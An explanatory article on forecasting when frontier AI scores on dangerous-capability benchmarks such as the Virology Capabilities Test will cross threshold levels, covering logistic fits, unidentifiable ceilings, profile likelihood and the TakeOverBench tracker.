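# Forecasting when AI benchmark scores will reach dangerous levels: ceilings, bootstrap medians and item response theory

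## What does it mean to forecast when a benchmark reaches a dangerous level?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, for comparing AI models. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it got right. Some benchmarks test skills that could do great harm if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or handling dangerous viruses. Forecasters fit a curve to past scores on such a benchmark, extend it, and find the date when it reaches a level they regard as dangerous. The date depends on a few statistical choices, and there is often too little data to tell which choices are right.

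Developers also look for dangerous skills in other ways, such as asking experts to try to misuse a model or paying for laboratory trials. But forecasting a trend requires results that are comparable over several years, and according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks are the only kind of test that allows easy comparison over time and between companies. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological-risk tests that Anthropic reported, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

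One of the most common benchmarks is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published. It has 322 questions. Each presents a laboratory experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, lists the scores of ten models on its page *Biological weapons development*. GPT-4o, from May 2024, got 19%. OpenAI's o1 reached 35% in December 2024, its o3 reached 44% in April 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 48% in November 2025. None of the other six models beat the highest score at the time.

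The frontier score is the best score any AI model has reached on a benchmark by a given date, so it never falls. Forecasters mostly work with these record scores, which reduces the ten results to four data points.

### Why the scores trace an S

A score that cannot go below 0 or above 100% cannot rise at a steady pace forever. At first the models solve only the few easiest tasks and the score creeps up. Then their ability passes the difficulty of the bulk of the tasks, and the score climbs fast. At the end only the hardest tasks remain, and the climb slows again. The usual formula for such a path is the logistic curve:

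y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here y(t) is the score at time t, and L is the ceiling that the score approaches. The growth rate k sets how steeply the curve rises, and the midpoint t0 is the time when the score is half of L. The curve is almost flat at first, steepens until t0, then levels off toward L without reaching it. With a ceiling of 100% and a growth rate of 1 per year, the score is 12% two years before the midpoint, 27% one year before, 73% one year after and 88% two years after.

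Because the score is bounded, its growth must eventually slow, but it need not follow this formula, whose two halves are symmetrical. The ceiling may also be below 100%, since some questions may have faulty answer keys. Early scores are little help in estimating the ceiling, because curves with different ceilings look much alike until they start to flatten.

A benchmark loses its use when models score near the top. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest level anyone has observed. They found saturation in 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied.

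### Capability thresholds and threshold scores

The idea of a dangerous level comes largely from AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would oblige a company to add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas and defines a High and a Critical level in each. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological or chemical threats. In cybersecurity, a model can be Critical if it finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In AI self-improvement, a model is High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

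The other large developers define their thresholds in the same way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two alternative tests for its threshold on automated AI research. The first is met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or the company expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include automation. Google sets the "Critical Capability Levels" in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) by tracing how a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the smallest set of abilities that would suffice.

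A capability threshold describes what a model can do, or help someone do, in the world. A threshold score is a number on a benchmark that a forecaster or developer treats as a sign of that ability. Only the threshold score can go on a chart, and someone has to argue that reaching it indicates the ability. OpenAI sets some scores in advance, which it calls "indicative thresholds", but bases its final decision on a broader judgment of the evidence. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed.

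OpenAI's model Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark about known software flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*. That score does not establish that Astra reached the Critical level, which concerns unknown flaws. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule out the Critical level, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It needed more evaluations before it gave Astra that designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

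Biology has a similar gap, between planning an experiment and carrying it out. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. This shows that a good result on a written task is weak evidence about performance in the laboratory. The trial used models from mid-2025, and a trial of this size can miss a moderate effect, so today's models may still give practical help.

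David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, makes the same complaint about cyber benchmarks. He told Axios that existing tests cover little more than the fundamentals (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). Armadin sells AI-driven security testing and has an interest in saying so, but it also reports that its own agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

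The capability thresholds can also change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework.

### From scores to a date in four steps

Developers sometimes extrapolate without a formula. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that its models' scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. This is enough for a company to decide whether to prepare, but it doesn't give a date when a model will reach that level.

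A formal forecast has four steps. The virology scores can illustrate them, though the arithmetic here is much simpler than a careful forecaster would use.

1. Collect the frontier scores. The choice here is which results count. A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and computing budget to get its best performance, and a record may belong to a model plus a great deal of added software. The forecaster must also decide whether to use one benchmark or many. For the virology test, the data are the four records from 19% to 48%.

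2. Fit a curve. The forecaster chooses the formula, the scale on which to fit it, and whether to assume a ceiling or estimate one. Suppose the ceiling is 100%. Then the logistic curve becomes a straight line once each score y is turned into its log-odds, ln(y / (100% − y)), and ordinary least squares will fit it. The four records give a growth rate of about 0.90 per year and a midpoint in October 2025.

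3. Choose a threshold score. Expert performance is a natural candidate. In *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, the average for expert virologists, working with internet access on questions from their own specialties, is 22.1%. By that standard the frontier crossed the line with o1, in December 2024. Someone who thinks that danger begins only when a model rarely makes mistakes might choose 80% instead, though nobody has shown that 80% marks anything in particular.

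4. Solve for the crossing date, the date at which the frontier score reaches the threshold score. Rearranging the logistic formula for a threshold score y* gives t* = t0 + (1/k) × ln(y* / (L − y*)). For 80% the second term is 1.39 / 0.90, or about a year and a half after the midpoint, which means May 2027. For 90% the answer is March 2028. The remaining choice is which date to report, since a forecaster can refit the curve many times and get many dates.

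Raising the threshold by ten percentage points delays the forecast crossing by almost eleven months, and the forecast dates for expert level and 80% are well over two years apart. If the ceiling is below the threshold, the formula has no solution and the forecast is that scores will never reach it.

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate the abilities of test-takers and the difficulties of test items together, from the test results alone. Applied to AI, IRT gives each AI model a single number, its latent ability, even if different models took different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale of general ability, comes from an IRT model.

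The bootstrap measures how much an estimate varies. The forecaster draws many new datasets at random from the original one, refits the curve to each, and records the date when each curve reaches the dangerous level. The bootstrap median is the middle of these dates. It may differ from the date given by the point fit, which is the single curve that best fits all the original data.

### TakeOverBench

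TakeOverBench, the website that supplied the virology scores, applies this method to a list of dangers. Two organisations run it: the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform public debate about threats to human survival, and PauseAI, which campaigns for a temporary halt to training the most powerful AI systems. They launched it on 22 January 2026 with the announcement *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*.

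The organisers started from a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which named nine dangerous capabilities. They looked through dozens of public benchmarks and matched the capabilities with the benchmarks they thought most rigorous and relevant. By April 2026 the site had nine entries, with separate ones for chemical and biological weapons, which the paper groups under weapons acquisition, and none for deception. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* listed the following scores at that time.

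| Capability | Benchmark | Frontier score | Months without an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | ChemBench | 66% | 13 |
| Biological weapons | Virology Capabilities Test | 48% | 4 |
| Cyber-offense | CyBench | 55% | 6 |
| AI development | MLE-bench | 61% | 4 |
| Long-horizon planning | METR time horizon | 12% | 4 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | 7 |
| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | 4 |
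| Persuasion and manipulation | MakeMeSay | 60% | 13 |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | 68% | 13 |

The site fits logistic curves to past records on bounded benchmarks and exponential growth to measures with no upper limit. It then anchors each projection by shifting the fitted curve to start from the latest record. In the virology illustration, the fitted curve is at about 52% in late November 2025, while the actual record was 48%. Shifting the curve to pass through 48%, with the same growth rate, moves the crossing date for 80% from May to July 2027. The drawback of anchoring is that a single result can shift the whole projection.

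Three of the nine scores were more than a year old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet held the self-proliferation record and Gemini 2.0 Flash held the persuasion record, though both models had long since been overtaken by newer ones. An old score is only a lower bound on what the best models of April 2026 could have scored, so forecasters who treat it as the current frontier will tend to put the crossing date too late. The organisers display the age of each score for this reason, and in the launch post they asked for more effort to run existing benchmarks on new models.

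PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory wrote that nobody knows exactly where the red lines for these capabilities are, and that even if we did, we would not always know how to measure them with benchmarks. They chose the virology test because the major developers share it, which makes it a good common measure but doesn't show that it closely tracks the ability to make a weapon.

The entry for long-horizon planning shows how an unknown red line affects a chart. It uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI model succeeds about half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation organisation METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method, which is to time human experts on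 a set of tasks and then find the task length at which a model's estimated chance of success is 50%.

Hours have no maximum, so to show a percentage, the site's organisers had to choose how many hours would count as 100%. At launch they used 8 hours. In a comment on the launch post, Thomas Kwa objected that METR did not consider 8 hours enough autonomy for a takeover and used 40 hours as a working lower bound. Kwa then softened this, calling the 40-hour figure an initial guess at a warning threshold. On 29 January, a week after the launch, the organisers changed the scale so that 100% meant 40 hours.

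The 12% in the table therefore represents a time horizon of about 4.8 hours, which would have been 60% on the old scale. Reaching 8 hours from there takes about 0.7 doublings, and reaching 40 hours takes about 3.1. If the time horizon doubled every six months, it would reach 8 hours in four to five months and 40 hours in about a year and a half.

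## Why do early scores say so little about where a curve will level off?

The forecast from the virology scores assumed a ceiling of 100%. It would be better to let the scores themselves determine the ceiling, but scores from the lower part of an S-curve contain very little information about its top. The reason lies in the equation that produces the logistic curve:

y' = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y' is the speed at which the score y rises, and the other symbols are as before. Dividing both sides by y gives the relative growth of the score, k(1 − y/L), so the ceiling L affects this rate only through the fraction y/L. Suppose k is 1 per year. At a score of 3%, the relative growth is 95% a year if the ceiling is 60%, and 97% a year if the ceiling is 100%. No realistic set of scores could reveal that difference. At a score of 30%, the rates are 50% and 70%, and the difference starts to show.

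While y is small beside L, the equation is nearly y' = ky, whose solutions are exponential curves with no ceiling at all. The formula for the logistic curve leads to the same place. Well before the midpoint t0, it is approximately

y(t) ≈ L exp(−k t0) × exp(kt)

The steepness of the growth gives k, and the height of the scores gives the product L exp(−k t0). Nothing in the scores separates L from t0. If a forecaster doubles the ceiling and moves the midpoint later by ln 2 / k, the product stays the same and so does the early curve. With k at 1 per year, that delay is 0.69 years:

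| Year | Score if the ceiling is 50% and the midpoint is year 0 | Score if the ceiling is 100% and the midpoint is year 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| −3 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| −2 | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| −1 | 13.4% | 15.5% |
| 0 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 36.6% | 57.6% |
| 2 | 44.0% | 78.7% |

The curves are less than half a point apart through year −2, and a slightly different growth rate would bring them even closer, but by year 2 the gap is 35 points.

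### Identifiable in principle, but not in practice

A parameter is identifiable if data can determine its value. Simpson and Baker (2024) distinguish two kinds of identifiability in *Parameter identifiability, parameter estimation and model prediction for differential equation models*. A parameter is structurally identifiable if an infinite amount of perfect data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the limited, noisy data available can determine it with reasonable confidence.

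Some models have parameters that even perfect data could not determine. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) gives the example of a population that grows logistically and also has a separate death rate d. Its equation is y' = k(1 − y/L)y − dy, which multiplies out to (k − d)y − (k/L)y². The data can reveal only the two coefficients, k − d and k/L, which are not enough to determine the three unknowns k, L and d.

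The ordinary logistic curve has no such defect. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) points out that three exact scores are enough to calculate k, L and t0. Even a generalised version with an extra exponent passes the test for its final level, according to *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*. But benchmark scores are not exact. Telling the two curves in the table apart by year −2 would require scores accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point, and on a test with 322 questions, like the virology test, one more correct answer raises the score by 0.3 points.

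### When even perfect scores are not enough

The calculation from three exact scores also assumes that growth is logistic, and Sandberg and colleagues see no general reason to believe that it is. They write the growth equation as y' = kH(y)y, where H is a damping factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In the logistic curve, H falls linearly as soon as y starts to grow. Growth could just as well continue undamped for a while and slow later.

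Their simplest example uses the damping factor H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), where y is the score and L is the ceiling. While y is below L/2, H equals 1 and growth is exactly exponential. Above L/2, H falls steadily until growth stops at L. Suppose two such curves have the same starting score and growth rate, but one has a ceiling of 60% and the other a ceiling of 100%. They are identical until the score reaches 30%, so a forecaster with unlimited error-free scores below 30% still couldn't determine which ceiling is right or when the curve will reach its midpoint.

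Even scores up to the midpoint do not fully determine where a curve will level off. Sandberg and colleagues also plotted curves that match up to the midpoint, at a height of one half, and then slow down at different rates. The curve with the weakest damping levels off at 1, and the one with the strongest levels off at two thirds.

Early data may say little about where a curve will level off because it can hide differences between groups. In a simulated epidemic, one tenth of the population had a different level of immunity and a different incubation period from the rest. Two quite different settings of these numbers gave the same case counts for 18 days, after which the counts diverged widely. Benchmarks could easily behave like this. If a test combines fairly easy questions with much harder ones, the first gains come almost entirely from the easy questions and are of little use for predicting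 how models will do on the hard ones.

Fitting a logistic curve to early scores still produces a value for L, the level where the curve flattens, but that value comes from the formula rather than the scores. Sandberg and colleagues call the resulting confidence "spurious certainty".

### Where early fits end up

Sandberg and colleagues took a slightly noisy sigmoid and plotted how badly each combination of ceiling and midpoint fit the data. With only the earliest data, a vast range of combinations fit equally well. With more data, the range shrank to a long, narrow band in which a higher ceiling went with a later midpoint, which is the trade-off between L and t0 in the approximate formula. A single best combination stood out only when the data covered enough of the curve.

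When many curves fit the early data about equally well, fitting software still reports just one, and it tends to be a curve whose midpoint is near the present. In another simulated epidemic, the researchers refitted a logistic curve as cases accumulated. The estimated midpoint kept moving forward with the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived, around day 20. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, so a midpoint near the present implies a ceiling of about twice the current value. If the best model on a benchmark scores 20%, an early fit will therefore tend to suggest a ceiling of around 40%, whatever the true ceiling is.

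Real forecasts have underestimated the ceiling. A paper from July 2020 used a logistic model to predict a worldwide total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. Sandberg and colleagues advise treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping sets in strongly at low values. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, but the time horizon has no upper bound, which leaves more room for dispute over whether it is levelling off.

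The same researchers tested how much it helps to know the growth rate. They simulated a logistic curve with k = 1, L = 1 and t0 = 0, and took five points before the midpoint, at times −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1. They added random noise to each point with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is larger than the true values at the first three points (0.007, 0.018 and 0.047). They then estimated L by Bayesian updating, which starts from a prior (a spread of values considered plausible before seeing the data) and reweights it by the data. They repeated the procedure 500 times.

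The true value of L was 1. The average estimate was 0.88 when k was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, and the researchers conclude that knowing the underlying process improves the estimate.

The closeness of both figures to the truth is weak evidence that the five data points helped, because the prior on L was uniform from 0 to 2, with a mean of exactly 1. A forecaster who ignored the data and reported the prior mean would have beaten both estimates. Measuring how much the data contributed would require repeating the test with a true ceiling well away from 1, such as 0.4 or 1.8. The averages also don't show how uncertain a single forecast would be. Across the 500 runs, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.14 when k was unknown and 0.19 when it was known, but Sandberg and colleagues warn that the uncertainty within a single run is far larger. A benchmark has only one history, so its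 forecaster always faces that larger uncertainty.

### How to check whether the scores determine the ceiling

Forecasters can use Fisher information to check whether different ceilings fit their scores almost equally well. It measures how sharply the fit worsens as a parameter moves away from its best value, which depends on how much the expected score changes when the parameter changes. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (Sharp, Browning and colleagues, 2022) gives the derivative of the logistic curve with respect to its ceiling. If the starting score and growth rate are known, and the score has grown well past its starting value, that derivative is about (y/L)², where y is the score and L is the ceiling.

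When a score is at a tenth of the ceiling, raising the ceiling by one point raises the score by only 0.01 points. The effect is 0.25 points at half the ceiling and 0.81 points at nine tenths. The Fisher information in a single score is the square of this effect divided by the variance of the noise, so a score at half the ceiling contains 625 times as much information about the ceiling as a score at a tenth of it. The inverse of the information is a lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimate. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the ceiling is at least 300 points for a score at a tenth of the ceiling, 12 points for a score at half, and 3.7 points for a score at nine tenths. These are best cases, because a real forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate from the same scores.

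A simulation by Sharp and colleagues shows that a curve's ceiling can be hard to estimate even with data from well past the midpoint. They modelled the regrowth of a coral reef with a ceiling of about 80% of the area, and drew 30 observations with noise of 2.3 points. In one version, all the observations came from two dates, when coral covered about 8% and 66% of the area. The confidence region for the growth rate and the ceiling was "extremely wide", even though the starting cover was known. The estimate improved when they took some of the 30 observations near the ceiling.

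With several unknown parameters, Fisher information becomes a matrix, and the trench is a direction in which the curvature is almost zero. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (Browning and Simpson, 2022) gives an extreme case, a four-parameter model of tumour growth. The curvature was about a billion times as large in the best-determined direction as in the worst. All four parameters were identifiable from perfect data, but data with realistic noise could not determine two of them precisely.

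A second tool, the profile likelihood, shows more directly how well the data determine a single parameter. The forecaster fixes the ceiling at some value, finds the best-fitting growth rate and midpoint for that ceiling, and records how good the fit is. Repeating this for many ceilings produces a profile. A sharp peak means the data determine the ceiling, while a flat profile means many ceilings fit about equally well. The usual measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the data under the model. Ceilings whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the highest value form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

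Simpson and Baker demonstrate the method by estimating the room temperature at which a cooling object's curve levels off. They simulated 11 noisy readings over 100 minutes, with a true room temperature of 20°C, and the best estimate was 25.4°C. Assuming a room temperature of 10°C lowered the log-likelihood by 5.8, enough to rule that value out. The likelihood profile had a clear peak because the readings extended to the plateau, with the object within about a degree of room temperature by the last one.

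Without data from the plateau, the profile can be flat on one side. Browning and Simpson fitted a logistic curve to 22 early measurements of a simulated tumour. The measurements gave a lower bound for the maximum size, since the tumour could not end up smaller than it already was, but no upper bound.

The four virology records are a small example. The table uses release dates to the nearest month and fits the curve directly to the scores by least squares. The typical miss is the root-mean-square distance between the scores and the fitted curve. The last two columns show how far the log-likelihood falls below that of the best fit under two assumptions about the noise.

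| Assumed ceiling | Typical miss | Fall if the noise is 3 points | Fall if the noise is 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 points | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 2.2 points | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 3.3 points | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 3.7 points | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The best-fitting ceiling is about 50%, just above the record of 48%, because the last two gains were small. The four scores rule out ceilings of 80% and 100% if the noise is 3 points, but neither if it is 4. Chance alone accounts for about 2.7 points on a 322-question test, assuming each question is an independent draw, and differences in elicitation and release timing add an unknown amount. Four scores are also too few to estimate the noise from the fit, since fitting three parameters leaves only one degree of freedom.

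The simplest check is to refit the curve after each new score and see whether the estimates stop changing much. After the third virology record, in April 2025, a logistic curve could pass exactly through all three scores, with a ceiling of about 64%. If o1 had been released a week earlier, that ceiling would have been about 59%. The fourth record lowered it to 50%. An estimate that changes this much with one new score, or a one-week shift in a release date, can't support a claim about where scores will level off.

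Whether these four scores count as early depends on the ceiling, which is unknown. If the ceiling is 50%, the curve's midpoint was in July 2024 and the scores cover nearly all of its upper half. If the ceiling is 100%, the midpoint was in October 2025 and three of the four scores came before it. Under one rule of thumb, predictions become reliable once the value exceeds a third of the ceiling, L, but forecasters can't apply it without knowing L. Sandberg and colleagues note that the Covid-19 study that proposed the rule greatly underestimated L.

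### Where extrapolating an S-curve has worked

A poorly determined ceiling matters less for short forecasts. *Classical Mathematical Models for Description and Prediction of Experimental Tumor Growth* (2014) found that some models with poorly determined parameters still predicted well, because different parameter values produce the same curve over a short period. Two recent AI studies even used S-curves to predict the later part of a process from the earlier part with great accuracy.

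*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a language model attempts problems and gets rewards for correct answers. It measured how the share of correct answers on a fixed set of maths problems rose with computing time. In the largest experiment, an S-curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

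Their estimate of the ceiling was also stable. It was 64.5% whether they fitted the curve from the start, from 1,500 GPU-hours or from 5,000, and 65.5% when they used the full 100,000 hours. They repeated a smaller version of the training three times, and the estimated ceiling varied by at most 1.5 points either way, so they adopted an error margin of 2 points.

The data behind this fit were far better than any series of frontier scores. The full run supplied about 75 measurements, roughly half of which were used for the fit. For each measurement, the model answered 1,000 problems 16 times, which reduces the chance error in its answers to about 0.4 points. All the measurements came from one model in a single training run, using the same procedure.

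Even so, the choice of formula mattered. A power law, another common choice in AI research, gave a ceiling of 100% when Khatri and colleagues fitted it from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and 74% when they started at 5,000. It gave the right ceiling only when they used data from much later in the run. They could reject the power law because they had the second half of the run to compare it with, but a forecaster extending frontier scores into the future has no later scores to check against.

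The other success is ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 long tasks in areas such as software, science and mathematics. AI agents worked on each task for 12 hours with regular feedback, and their best score so far was tracked. *EdgeBench* fitted an S-curve to the average of these scores across all tasks for the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict the rest. For all five models, the typical error was below one point on a 100-point scale.

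This test was easier than it may look, because the models had already made most of their progress. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 48.1 after six hours and 51.3 after twelve. Across the five models, the six-hour score was between 88% and 94% of the final one, so a forecast of no further progress would have been off by only 2.0 to 4.5 points. The fits came from the upper part of the curve, where the scores do contain information about the ceiling.

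The accuracy also depended on averaging. Scores on a single task often had long plateaus and sudden jumps, and the fit improved steadily as ByteDance Seed averaged over more tasks. Even with all 134 tasks, different S-shaped curves fit the data almost equally well. Over the full runs, the error was 0.390 points for the researchers' preferred curve and between 0.398 and 0.404 for three alternatives, so they chose between them on theoretical grounds. They also caution that the fitted ceiling describes what is attainable over the period they fitted and may not be an absolute limit.

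In both studies, the researchers controlled the variable on the horizontal axis, either computing time or working time, and the forecast covered roughly one doubling of it. Frontier scores are plotted against calendar date, and each record comes from a different model, often from a different company, with different training and elicitation.

Those differences can change the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in one part of their system, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Larger models and longer answers raised it too. Their curve predicted well because they held such things constant during a run. AI companies compete to change them, so successive record scores come from different training methods, and no single method sets the curve's ceiling.

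More questions and repeated runs would make each frontier score more precise, but they can't add data points between past records. Forecasters therefore need evidence about the ceiling from other sources, such as an audit of how many questions have faulty answer keys. Otherwise they have to assume a ceiling, and the forecast crossing date will depend on that assumption.

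## How far does the assumed ceiling move the crossing date?

Forecasters cannot determine the ceiling from early scores, so most have to assume one. A wrong assumption may shift the crossing date by a couple of weeks or lead them to forecast that scores will never reach the threshold, depending mostly on how close the threshold is to the ceiling.

The formula for the crossing date shows why. With c for the threshold score, it is

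t* = t0 + (1/k) ln(c / (L − c))

The ceiling L affects the crossing date through the gap L − c, where c is the threshold. As L falls toward c, the gap shrinks to zero, so the fraction grows without limit and the crossing date moves later without limit.

### An example with two scores

Suppose the frontier score was 20% in year 0 and 50% in year 1. For any assumed ceiling L, these two scores determine a single logistic curve, because ln(y / (L − y)) rises in a straight line over time, where y is the score and the slope k is the growth rate. With a ceiling of 95%, this expression equals ln(20/75) = −1.32 in year 0 and ln(50/45) = 0.11 in year 1. The growth rate is therefore 1.43 per year, and the line crosses zero at the curve's midpoint, year 0.93. The curve reaches a threshold of 90% at 0.93 + ln(90/5) / 1.43, or year 2.95.

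| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate | Midpoint | Reaches 60% | Reaches 80% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.39 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.58 |
| 95% | 1.43 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 2.10 | 2.95 |
| 92% | 1.46 | 0.88 | 1.31 | 2.18 | 3.50 |
| 85% | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 2.57 | never |

For a threshold of 60%, the four ceilings give crossing dates within 17 days of each other. For 80%, the dates span about seven months. For 90%, they range from the middle of year 2 to never, even though all four curves fit the two scores perfectly.

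The 60% dates agree closely partly because 60% is only ten points above the last score, and partly because the curve is refitted for each ceiling. A lower ceiling increases the fraction c / (L − c), which delays the crossing, but the refitted curve must climb more steeply to pass through the same two scores, which makes the crossing earlier. If the growth rate and midpoint stayed at their values for a 100% ceiling, lowering the ceiling to 85% would delay the 60% crossing to year 1.63. With refitting, the crossing comes at year 1.34.

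When the ceiling is close to the 90% threshold, the first effect far outweighs the second. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 99% delays the 90% crossing by 19 days, but lowering it from 92% to 91% delays it by more than five months. One percentage point is five questions on a 500-question test. With a ceiling of 90.1%, the crossing comes in year 5.46.

The virology forecast behaves the same way. The log-odds fit to the four records reaches 80% in May 2027 with a ceiling of 100%, around October 2027 with a ceiling of 90%, and around April 2028 with a ceiling of 85%. So the ceiling matters mainly for thresholds close to it, which are the ones someone might choose if they think danger begins when a model almost never fails.

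### Fixing the ceiling at 100%

The simplest approach is to assume that a perfect score is possible. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this when they forecast the scores of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. They fixed the top of their S-curve at 1, a perfect score, and fitted only its steepness and position.

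This avoids estimating a number that cannot be determined from the data. In the example above, it also gives the earliest crossing date of any possible ceiling. A forecaster who wants early warning may prefer to err in that direction, but should then present the date as the early end of a range.

How far the assumed ceiling moves the crossing date depends on the threshold. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026, and they also estimated when agents would reach 90%. If one question in twenty is faulty and the true ceiling is 95%, the date for crossing 90% is sensitive to the assumed ceiling. If one in ten is faulty, the ceiling is 90% and the curve never reaches the threshold.

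### Estimating the ceiling freely

A forecaster can instead estimate the ceiling from the data, along with the curve's other parameters. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the frontier scores on five well-known benchmarks. Like the logistic curve, the Gompertz curve is S-shaped, but it is steepest at about 37% of its ceiling and then slows more gradually. Both S-curves had four parameters, and each benchmark had between seven and ten frontier scores.

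Krakauer used the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to choose among the shapes. The AIC falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter. A lower AIC is better, but a difference of one or two is usually too small to justify choosing one shape over another.

| Benchmark | Frontier scores | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, line | Ceiling of the chosen curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
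| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none (line) |
| MATH (mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none (line) |

The ceilings for MMLU and GPQA Diamond look sensible, since a few faulty questions could well hold scores to 92% or 94%. But the evidence for the MMLU ceiling is thin, because a straight line, which has no ceiling, fits almost as well after AIC's penalty for extra parameters. On GPQA Diamond, a straight line fits much worse than the curves, so the scores do bend. The height of that ceiling is still uncertain, though, because the logistic and Gompertz curves fit equally well, and a Gompertz curve usually levels off higher than a logistic curve fitted to the same scores.

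The HumanEval ceiling of 104% is impossible because scores cannot exceed 100%. Krakauer reads it as a sign of "no saturation yet", which is a reasonable description of the scores, but the ceiling would be a poor basis for forecasting a date. In the two-score example, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 104% reaches 90% in year 2.43, about two months earlier than with a ceiling of 100%, and reaches a perfect score in year 3.43. A forecaster could limit the ceiling to at most 100%, but whenever the fit reaches that limit, the result is the same as fixing the ceiling at 100%.

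Estimating the ceiling from the data can also produce one that is too low. The ceiling that best fits the four virology records is about 50%, which would mean that no model ever reaches 80%.

### Lowering the ceiling for faulty questions

The third practice is to look beyond the scores for evidence about the ceiling. If 8% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys or impossible requirements, 92% seems a natural maximum. SWE-bench Verified is a good test of this idea because several teams have audited it.

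The benchmark consists of 500 real bugs from public Python software. A model receives the code and a description of the bug, then writes a fix that must pass tests the model cannot see. If a test is too strict, it may reject a correct fix, and even a perfect engineer would then score below 100%.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found 85 problems that none of the five best entries on the public leaderboard at the time had solved. They examined 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid. If the same share of all 85 is invalid, about 6% of the benchmark is faulty. If that rate also holds for problems that only one or two of the entries had solved, the total rises to 10%. They judged strictly, to find an upper limit, and put the error rate at 5 to 10%, which implies a ceiling between 90% and 95%.

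The models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had, between them, solved 87% of the problems. The ceiling is at least that high, since each of those problems is evidently solvable, and the share can only rise as more models try. Epoch AI used both figures to argue that faulty questions probably weren't what had limited the best score to about 81% at the end of 2025.

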